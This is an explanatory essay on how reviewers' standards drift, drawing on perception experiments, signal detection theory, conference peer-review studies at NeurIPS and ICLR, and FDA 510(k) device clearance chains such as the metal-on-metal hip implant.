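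Relative judgment can therefore loosen or tighten a standard. The hospital panel compared each agent with the last one it had approved, and each of those was riskier than the one before, so a risky new agent looked ordinary. If applicants to an ethics board have learned to remove obvious problems, the files it reviews look better every year, and the board may start objecting to things it used to allow.

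### Warnings, rewards and replications

Levari and colleagues told 39 students whether blue dots would become rarer, and those who faced the decrease still widened their idea of blue. In a further study with 91 students, some were told to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and some of those could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent participants. This widening appeared in every group that saw fewer blue dots. Compared with the group given no instruction, it was about 30% smaller in the statistical model when students had both the instruction and the chance of a prize, and about 27% larger when they had the instruction alone.

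A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive. The students also had to rely on memory to be consistent, because they couldn't look up what they had said about a similar dot. A reviewing body can check its files, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of trying to be consistent than about the effect of keeping good records.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) copied the design of the proposals study and had 138 students judge whether each of 240 statements described a mental illness. The students' idea of mental illness widened as clear examples became rare, but the effect was small, and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

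Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology studies, repeated an experiment on judgments of women's body size in 2024. The original had 419 participants and the rerun had 201. The rerun's estimated effect was about a seventh of the original's and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replicators blamed the design of both studies, which rarely showed participants bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to shift. A researcher who had reproduced the first dot study's results reported on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page in March 2026 that a student's attempt to repeat the experiment online had failed.

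*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* found a weaker effect in older people than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgments. In a computer model of their answers, part of the difference came from older participants' tendency to repeat their previous response. Most ethics board members are older than Harvard undergraduates, so the student experiment may overstate how far the boards' standards would move.

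The evidence for this kind of drift is fairly good for judgments of colour but thinner for complex judgments like those of an ethics board, so drift on a real board is a possibility worth testing.

### A moved criterion or lost sensitivity

A reviewer who starts approving bad cases may have stopped noticing their flaws, or may now want more evidence before rejecting them. Signal detection theory calls the first a loss of *sensitivity* and the second a change of *criterion*. A reviewing body's standard is a criterion in this sense.

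Let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here *d*′ is sensitivity and *c* is the criterion. A reviewer who rejects at random has a *d*′ of zero. A positive *c* means a reluctance to reject. Psychologists call that reluctance "conservative", which is confusing here because it makes a reviewer lenient.

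| Invented reviewer | Bad cases rejected | Good cases rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More lenient | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Stricter | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Less able to tell cases apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The lenient reviewer and the less able one both catch 69% of bad cases, so a test with only seeded bad cases would show no difference between them. Adding seeded good cases would show the difference, because the less able reviewer wrongly rejects more than four times as many good cases as the lenient one.

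The remedies also differ. A reviewer whose criterion has moved needs a fixed reference for where to draw the line, while one who has lost sensitivity needs better information, better tools or a rest. Reminding the less sensitive reviewer to be strict would mostly produce more wrongful rejections.

### Why rare dangers get missed

Research on visual search seems at first to contradict Levari and colleagues. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer, which is the opposite of what a safety reviewer looking for rare flaws would want. They missed 7% when half the images contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

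Later experiments with guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays also found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. Most of the increase in misses came from a shift in criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before they reported a target. People also answered faster when targets were rare, which suggests that they stopped searching sooner. The two experiments in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* found more misses for rarer targets whether or not the targets were threatening.

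People looking for rare weapons became more lenient, while people looking for rare blue dots became stricter. Researchers from both lines of work investigated why in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). They suspected that the difference depended on whether participants learned the right answer after each trial. They tested 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both halves, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

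Once blue dots became rare, people who got feedback called fewer dots blue, while people who got none called more dots blue, as in Levari's studies. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed in either case. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and feedback again made them more reluctant to put shapes in the rare category. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they had not already done the half of the experiment with feedback. Those who had done that half first remained reluctant.

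Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track how often they give each answer and how often they are wrong. Without feedback, they can track only how often they give each answer. When blue dots become rare, they notice that they seldom answer "blue", suspect that they have grown too reluctant to do so, and start answering "blue" more readily. With feedback, they also see their mistakes. Most of these are now false alarms because most dots aren't blue, and people reduce them by answering "blue" less often.

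This pressure can be strong. Suppose the first reviewer in the table judges 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. The reviewer approves 16 bad cases and rejects 143 good ones, for a total of 159 errors. Moving to the criterion that minimises total errors, about 1.1, would cut the total by more than half, to 70. The reviewer would then reject only 16 good cases but approve 54 of the 100 bad ones.

Moving the criterion in this way is sensible if the two kinds of error matter equally. But if approving a bad case does nine times as much damage as rejecting a good one, the best criterion in this example is back at zero. Whether the change counts as drift therefore depends on whether the reviewing body is meant to make as few errors as possible or to do as little damage as possible. Simple feedback of "right" or "wrong" pushes people towards making fewer errors, even if their job is to limit damage.

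Machines trained to make few errors also favor the more common category. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories. In a test where one category was much rarer, the network correctly identified nearly every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one.

### Do professionals hold their standard better?

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) repeated the feedback experiment with a medical task. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The study compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists, on images that three specialists had rated. In each half of the experiment, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images.

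The professionals answered 80% of the trials correctly, against 68% for the novices. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when these became rarer, though the professionals' criterion shifted less. Reviewing more than 1,000 blood smears a year did not significantly reduce the shift. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly, so the experiment did not find the widening of the category that appears with coloured dots. This is perhaps because people have a firmer idea of what a blast cell is than of which colours count as purple.

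The order of the two halves also mattered. Novices who began with feedback learned to be reluctant to report blast cells while those cells were rare. Blast cells were common again in the half without feedback, but the novices started it with an average criterion of about 0.9 and stayed there over the first 120 images. For the first reviewer in the table, a criterion of 0.9 would mean catching about 54% of bad cases instead of 84%. A reviewing body could similarly learn leniency in a good period and carry it into a bad one if it had no sign that the cases had changed.

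The professionals who began without feedback were already reluctant to call a cell a blast, with an average criterion of 0.37. Lyu and colleagues think they may have brought this habit from workplaces where blast cells are uncommon. Other studies they review found more misses when people knew or had heard that targets were rare, even without feedback.

Most reviewing bodies fall between the two laboratory conditions. They see outcomes only for cases they approve, so they never learn of their wrongful rejections, the errors that made participants more lenient in the feedback experiments. But after a long period without reported problems, they may come to believe that bad cases are rare, and that belief alone can make people lenient. The 2021 study left the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback for future work. It proposed adding cases with known answers to a professional's workload, as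 airport screening systems do with images of weapons.

### Filling in outcomes that nobody saw

When people don't see the outcomes of cases they rejected, they may learn only from the outcomes they saw, or they may fill in the missing ones with what they expected to happen. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found evidence for something like the second. In a simple decision task, people used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, and what they took from it went beyond a record of the outcomes.

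The two habits lead to very different beliefs. Suppose a panel reviews 100 agents, approves 40 and finds that 36 of those are safe. Of the 60 it rejects, 30 are also safe, but the panel can't know this.

| How the panel treats the rejected agents | Share of all agents it believes safe |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and generalises from the approved ones | 90% |
| Assumes that they were all unsafe | 36% |
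| Knows the truth | 66% |

A panel that ignored the missing outcomes would think applicants safer than they are and might relax its standards. If it instead filled them in with what it expected, it would overestimate the danger, and each rejection would seem to confirm that rejecting was right. This is another way a panel could become stricter, even without a change in the mix of cases.

Elwin and colleagues also found that learning from selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common worry. Imagining the outcomes they don't see can work well for people whose expectations are roughly right. If they reject a type of case because they believe it is dangerous, and it usually is, they lose little by assuming that every rejected case was dangerous. This causes problems when a rule was wrong at the start or the world has changed since, because imagined outcomes can't correct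 the expectations that produced them.

### Lucky escapes

Even an outcome that people see can mislead them if luck produced it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA personnel to evaluate a fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager had skipped some checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of a chance alignment with the sun. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

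Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed. But the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one whose mission failed, and their missions had the same flaw and differed only in the position of the sun. Students and NASA personnel both made the mistake of rating these two managers differently.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm that might disable it. Participants who knew that earlier drives had come through similar storms were more willing to take the risk than those who didn't, even though both groups had the same estimate of the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the danger feel smaller.

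Like the hospital panel's quiet half-years, one escape should change a reviewer's estimate of the risk only slightly. A reviewer who thought a 10% and a 20% chance of failure equally likely should, after one escape, put the probability of the 10% figure at about 53%. If a reliable estimate of the risk already exists, as it did for the rover, one escape should barely change it.

In later work on hurricanes and other hazards, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people tended to become less cautious when the description of a near miss stressed that no harm had occurred. When the description included a sign of how close the harm had come, this complacency faded or reversed. A hospital record that reads "nurse corrected the dose, no harm" may therefore reassure the hospital's panel. The panel is more likely to worry if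 the same event is recorded as "the agent ordered ten times the safe dose and a nurse happened to notice."

### Chains of people

These experiments tested people one at a time, but members of a reviewing body also learn from their predecessors. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) studied this with chains of people who learned how one quantity depended on another. The first person in a chain learned from examples the researchers chose, and each later person learned from the previous person's test answers.

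The chains started from different relationships between two quantities, including ones where the second fell as the first rose. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that people converged within one to four handovers on a straight line in which both quantities rose together. This fits the proof that a chain of idealised learners ends up at its members' prior expectations.

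The speed is worrying for reviewing bodies because the people in the chains were trying to reproduce what they had learned. A panel could lose a surprising early discovery after a few changes of membership unless it recorded the discovery and its evidence, which participants in the chains could not do.

Guo and colleagues ran similar chains with two language models. In each of ten generations, they trained the original model on 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written. One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose for three generations and then fell below its starting level. Keeping only the 70% of passages that another model scored as most useful for tasks such as answering questions about them prevented the decline, but discarding 30% at random did not. The experiment was about language, not safety standards,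 but the successful filter worked much like an anchor because its scores came from outside the chain.

### When experience deserves trust

Reviewers often defend their rulings by appealing to experience. Psychologists long disagreed about when to trust intuition based on experience. Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman studied people whose confident predictions were often poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

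Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and complete, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so probably gave many of them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident.

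The same reviewer can work in both kinds of environment. A doctor on the hospital panel who compares a drafted note with a recording of the consultation learns within minutes whether a suspicion was right, and may become very good at spotting errors. But the doctor gets almost no useful feedback when predicting whether an agent will seriously harm one patient in 20,000 or one in 2,000. People can easily mistake skill at the first task for skill at the second. The blood-cell study gives another reason for caution, because professionals who were clearly better at recognising the cells still moved their criterion when blast cells became rarer.

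It is uncertain how far these findings apply to institutions. Participants spent about an hour or less on the blood-cell experiment, and most of the judgments in these studies had no consequences for anyone. Drift means a lasting change, but Albrecht and Spektor note that it isn't clear whether widened categories persist or only reflect the last few cases. Members of a panel that meets once a month may have forgotten the previous batch by the time they read the next.

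The participants also worked alone, without written rules or colleagues who could object. Discussion could keep a committee's standard stable if members remember different cases, or make it drift further if they have all just read the same ones. High stakes might make reviewers more careful, but they can also bring pressure from applicants and employers that no laboratory task included.

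## Peer review: measuring whether reviewers' standards have moved

Scientific peer review offers a record of real reviewers working over many years, unlike the laboratory experiments. Researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, a few other researchers score and comment on it, and an editor or senior reviewer accepts or rejects it. NeurIPS and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are two of the largest conferences in AI research.

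ICLR is especially useful because it publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) counts 490 submissions in 2017 and 11,672 in 2025. Reviewers seldom find out whether they judged these papers well, because an error may take years to surface and nobody then tells the reviewers who missed it. But seeing outcomes only for approved work is less of a problem here than for a hospital panel, because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere, where anyone can follow what happens to them.

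The NeurIPS review form reserves its three highest scores for papers that would rank in the top 50%, 15% or 5% of accepted NeurIPS papers, so a reviewer has to compare a new paper with earlier approvals. The 2014 instructions used this scale but also told reviewers to make absolute judgments.

### Two committees for one paper

In 2014, the two NeurIPS program chairs tested how much the conference's decisions depended on who reviewed a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each chosen paper and divided the reviewers at random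 between two copies of it. The reviewers didn't know about the second copy, but the submitting authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
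| Share of acceptances that the other committee would have rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

If each committee in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed on only 23%, but about half of the accepted papers would still have changed on a rerun. Overall disagreement was lower because the committees agreed on many rejections. Accounts of both the 2014 and 2021 experiments mention a figure of 50.6%, but Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that this was the share of acceptances that survived the second committee in 2014 and the share that didn't in 2021.

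Many of the disagreements were close calls. If we count near misses as agreement, the 2021 figure falls to 16%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in only 7%. However, on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. The committees agreed least about the best work. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

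### Why disagreement doesn't reveal drift

These experiments measure noise in reviewers' decisions. Both committees came from the same pool of reviewers in the same year. If everyone in that pool had become more lenient since 2014, both committees would have too, and they could have disagreed just as often as before.

The acceptance rate wouldn't reveal the change either. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in both years. When a conference accepts a roughly fixed share, its absolute standard rises and falls with the quality of submissions, even if no reviewer intends it. The hospital panel has no quota, so its approval rate is somewhat more informative.

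Cortes and Lawrence also tried to separate reviewers' standards from their opinions. Their model treats each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's overall generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. These contributed 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 to the variance of the scores, so reviewers differed much more about particular papers than in overall generosity. But the model measures generosity relative to other reviewers in the same year. If all reviewers became more generous, average scores would rise, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether standards had loosened or the papers had improved.

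Comparing the two experiments can at least show whether noise has grown, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that it had. The 2014 experiment was small, though, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change. Huang used public scores to simulate pairs of ICLR committees for every year from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend. When every simulated committee had two reviewers, disagreement seemed to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. Once Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points, which could easily be chance. The simulated committees agreed more than the real NeurIPS committees did, so the exact levels are uncertain.

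### Do citations count as ground truth?

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

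Part of this contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities varies little. The reviewers' success with poor papers was also modest, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

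Citations are a poor substitute for ground truth. They miss a paper's influence on industry and government, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, and they partly reflect how fashionable a topic is and how well a paper is advertised, as Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues point out in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026). They may also depend on the reviewers' decision, because acceptance at a famous conference brings a paper more readers, some of whom will cite it. If reviewers began to favour a certain kind of paper, researchers would read and cite more of it, and the citations would appear to prove the reviewers right. Citations therefore aren't a fixed standard for measuring drift, although a heavily cited rejected paper is still a good reason to ask what the reviewers missed.

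Newer studies also find that scores and citations measure different things. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another large AI conference, predicted citations better than review scores did. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses citation patterns to estimate how much a paper redirected later research. On that measure, 8,586 accepted ICLR papers and 13,716 rejected ones were practically the same. This could mean that reviewers cannot recognise influential work, or that they mostly look for something else, such as sound reasoning.

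Counting errors in published papers comes closer to ground truth, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who accepted it. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 published AI papers. Human experts confirmed 83% of the reported errors they examined, and the checker found 60% of the errors the researchers planted to test it. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation.

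Even this doesn't establish that reviewers became more tolerant of errors. Authors may be submitting papers with more mistakes, or busier reviewers may be detecting fewer of them without having changed their standards. Running the same checker on rejected ICLR papers would show whether submissions as a whole had become more error-prone.

### Separating changed reviewers from changed papers

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, compared human reviewers with a frozen rater on a much narrower question. AI can now produce elaborate prose easily, and Zheng tested whether ICLR reviewers still give higher scores to papers that contain it.

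*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) had already examined how the readability of ICLR papers related to their acceptance. According to Zheng, it found that this relationship changed around 2024. That could be because reviewers value different things or because different papers now contain elaborate prose. Zheng tried to separate these two explanations in four steps.

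1. Zheng measured how heavily the abstracts of 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025 relied on words of three or more syllables, leaving out the field's technical terms. Authors often revise their abstracts after review, so Zheng recovered the submitted versions wherever possible.
2. For each year, Zheng used the 124,615 human reviews to estimate the weight that reviewers gave to this vocabulary. A weight of +0.142 means that a paper whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more elaborate than average scored 0.142 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for jargon, variety of sentence length and length of abstract.
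3. Zheng then estimated the same weight from 81,850 machine reviews of submissions from all eight years. One family of language models had written all of them between February and April 2025.
4. Finally, Zheng subtracted the change in the machine's weight from the change in the human weight.

The subtraction works because the machine's way of scoring was the same for every year's papers. If its weight changed, the papers must have changed. If changes in the papers affect both weights equally, then

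change in reviewers = change in human weight − change in machine weight

Between 2018 and 2025, the human weight fell from +0.142 to −0.015, a change of −0.157. The machine's weight rose from +0.080 to +0.082, a change of +0.002. The method attributes the difference between these changes, −0.159, to the reviewers.

| ICLR year | Human weight | Machine weight | Average elaborateness of abstracts (index) |
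|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 | 32.7 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 | 33.4 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 | 34.3 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 | 34.9 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 | 35.7 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 | 36.3 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 | 40.7 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 | 43.2 |

Comparing only the first and last years makes the decline look larger and smoother than it was. The human weight fell almost to zero by 2020 and then recovered, and the 2018 figure is based on only 922 papers. Using all eight years, Zheng estimated that the human weight fell by 0.010 a year relative to the machine's, or 0.07 over seven years. That is less than half the difference between the first and last years. The effect on scores was small even at the start. In 2018–2020, going from a typical abstract to one more elaborate than 90% of the others raised human reviewers' scores by 0.075 standard deviations.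 By 2023–2025, it raised them by almost nothing.

Zheng then checked whether the method would find a change where there was none by replacing the elaborate words with 40 lists of random, moderately common words. The trends clustered around zero, and none was as large as the real one. Shuffling the year labels 30 times didn't produce a comparable trend either. These placebo tests make it unlikely that all the human weights were shrinking together, for instance because the pool of reviewers had changed. Reviewers also continued to reward varied sentence lengths, which the machine ignored throughout.

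### What the placebo tests leave open

Zheng describes a single prompt for the frozen rater, meaning one fixed set of instructions to the model. But Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), who produced the machine reviews in *Gen-Review*, used three prompts for each paper. One steered the model towards acceptance, one towards rejection and one was neutral. Zheng's totals work out at about three machine reviews per paper, so the data probably include all three kinds. The rater still counts as frozen if every paper received the same three prompts, but steering the verdict may have made its scores less sensitive to what was in the papers.

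A more serious problem is the assumption that changes in the papers affect human and machine weights similarly, which the study's design can't guarantee. Zheng requires only that such changes not push the two weights in opposite directions, and treats the placebo tests as a check, but this requirement seems too weak. Suppose that in 2018 elaborate prose came mostly from careful authors, and that by 2025 anyone could get it from a chatbot. Reviewers who recognise careful work and never cared about vocabulary would then appear to give elaborate words less and less weight, because those words no longer accompanied careful work. A machine that responded to the words themselves would give them the same weight as before. Subtracting one weight from the other would then make a change in the papers look like a change in the reviewers' standards. The placebo tests' random words can't rule this out,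 because chatbots gave authors no reason to fill their papers with them.

The timing is some evidence that the reviewers themselves changed. The human weight was already near zero for ICLR 2023, whose papers were written before ChatGPT's release and used only slightly more elaborate words than the previous year's. Zheng infers that the reviewers changed before the papers did. But the weight had been just as low in 2020 and then recovered, so another low year isn't strong evidence.

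### When moving the standard is right

If the reviewers did change, they may have had a good reason. Elaborate prose can indicate effort when it is hard to write, but it indicates much less once a chatbot can supply it on request. In economic models of signals that people can fake, a sensible judge gives a signal less weight as it becomes easier to fake. A reviewer who did this would be responding to a change in the evidence, so the shift wouldn't count as drift. Zheng adds that a mere change of taste would look the same in the data, and that the study can't show whether any paper got the right decision.

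On this reading, the standard that went out of date was the frozen rater's. The problem would not have been visible in its overall scores, which had a correlation of about 0.25 with human scores, not far below the agreement of roughly 0.34 that earlier research found between human reviewers.

The same thing could happen on a hospital panel. Its members might once have treated a thorough, well-written risk assessment as a sign of a careful developer. When language models can write such assessments in minutes, the panel ought to give the assessments less weight and spend more time testing the agent.

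### Reviews that look as good but overlap more

Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of the median peer review, although many researchers believe that peer review is getting worse. In a few of the years studied, the median improved slightly. They used samples of about 1,000 reviews per year from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology. Their six measures included how many points a review made, how easily authors could act on its criticisms, and how often it referred to specific parts of the paper. The combined score agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings of review quality.

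They offer several explanations for why their results don't match researchers' impressions. Reviews may have declined in ways they didn't measure, or before their data begin. Or the share of bad reviews may have stayed the same while submissions multiplied, so more authors receive a bad review and complain about it.

These measures also assess how useful a review's text is rather than the standard the reviewer applied. A reviewer can write specific, helpful comments and then recommend a paper that an equally thorough reviewer would have turned down five years earlier. Because Kuznetsov and colleagues scored each review separately, they couldn't tell how much a second or third reviewer adds to the first.

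Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how much reviews of the same paper overlap. A language model listed the distinct problems each review raised and matched them across the paper's reviews. Gusev defined the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference. The number of problems per review hardly changed, at 7.2 and then 7.3, but a third review added 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12, so a set of three reviews had become less informative.

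AI assistance probably explains part of the increase. At these two conferences, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and Gusev can't say how much of this came from AI use that the detector missed. The comparison also covers only one year, because the earlier ICLR reviews in Gusev's data came from a later stage of the process and aren't directly comparable.

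If reviewers rely on similar AI tools, peer review could look more reliable than it is. Two committees may agree more often, and a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment would then find less noise, but the committees would also tend to miss the same flaws. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this problem with two committees that choose papers by counting each paper's references. The committees would agree with each other and still choose badly.

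### Is precedent responsible?

None of this establishes that past approvals caused reviewers' standards to drift. What reviewers reward appears to have changed in only one way, and that change could plausibly have come from prose becoming easier to produce rather than from reviewers' own past decisions. When reviewers repeat the same criticisms, shared software is a likelier cause than shared precedents.

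The most direct evidence of how earlier decisions affect reviewers comes from a randomised experiment by Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), reported in *Prior and Prejudice*. They asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, to review 19 papers, and told some of them that a similar conference had already rejected the paper they were reviewing. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). An earlier rejection is some evidence against a paper, so a small deduction might be reasonable. But the NeurIPS experiments show how much a rejection can depend on luck, and a reviewer who defers to one may help reject a paper again because it was unlucky the first time.

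This resembles the start of an informational cascade about a single paper. For standards to drift, the earlier ruling would also have to change how reviewers judge other papers. The experiment also tested only the influence of a rejection, whereas the hospital panel went wrong by following approvals.

A conference could look for drift caused by precedent in its own records. Some reviewers happen to serve on committees that accept weak papers, and others on committees that reject similar ones. If precedent shifts standards, the first group should be more lenient on different papers the following year. Outsiders can't run this test on ICLR's public data, which don't identify reviewers, but the organisers know who reviewed what. Asking today's reviewers to judge old papers again would be less useful than it is for the hospital panel. They could recheck the proofs in a 2018 paper, but they couldn't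 fairly judge whether the paper's central idea was new, because they have spent years reading the work that followed.

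## Medical devices and ethics boards: approval by comparison with earlier approvals

Peer reviewers don't have to consult earlier decisions, but US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to do so for most medical devices sold in the United States. The FDA asks whether a new device is equivalent to one already on the market, and a device that passes can then serve as the comparison for the next. Because the FDA publishes its clearances and recalls, researchers can follow these chains and see what became of the devices.

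### How the FDA clears a device

Congress set up the system in 1976. It put low-risk devices such as toothbrushes in class I, moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps in class II and high-risk devices in class III. Class III devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Most other devices that need review go through the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and names an older device, the *predicate*, for comparison. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that the agency then works through several questions.

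1. Is the predicate eligible? It must have been on the market before 28 May 1976, have moved down from class III, or have come through the 510(k) route itself.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the application fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are "substantially equivalent" and the FDA clears the new one.
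4. If they differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the application fails.
5. If not, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? If so, the FDA clears it.

The first question creates chains, because every cleared device can serve as a predicate for later devices. The fourth leaves much room for judgment. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 critique of the system, reports that 14% of cleared devices differed technologically from their predicates. It also reports that the FDA let a company use the route for a device that treats depression with a magnetic field. The predicate was electroconvulsive therapy, which uses electric current to cause a seizure.

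This test guarantees that the last device in a chain is at least as safe as the first only if each comparison is exact, and real comparisons are not. If each clearance let through a device 2% riskier than its predicate, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the risk would double after 35 clearances.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the full chain of earlier clearances that led to the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Such hips belonged to class III, but the law temporarily let some class III devices use the 510(k) route, and 19 types were still using it in December 2012. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study.

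That clearance rested on a chain of 95 devices spanning more than five decades. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the ASR XL, at the end of the chain, resembled earlier hips in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, although the ball was larger than before. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate" because each feature had a precedent but no earlier hip had combined all three.

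The chain began with three hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hip implants. The law still allowed the comparison because a device stops being eligible as a predicate only if the FDA takes it off the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Withdrawal by the manufacturer doesn't disqualify it, and neither does a voluntary recall, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) points out.

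The ASR XL also did badly. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. Australia's registry had identified the problem by September 2008, two months after the US clearance. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, it had reported high rates of repeat surgery as early as 2007 for the ASR, which DePuy first sold as a closely related resurfacing implant. Registries like these come close to ground truth because they record operations regardless of what the regulator decided, but the 510(k) test gave the FDA no reason to wait for registry data before clearing a device.

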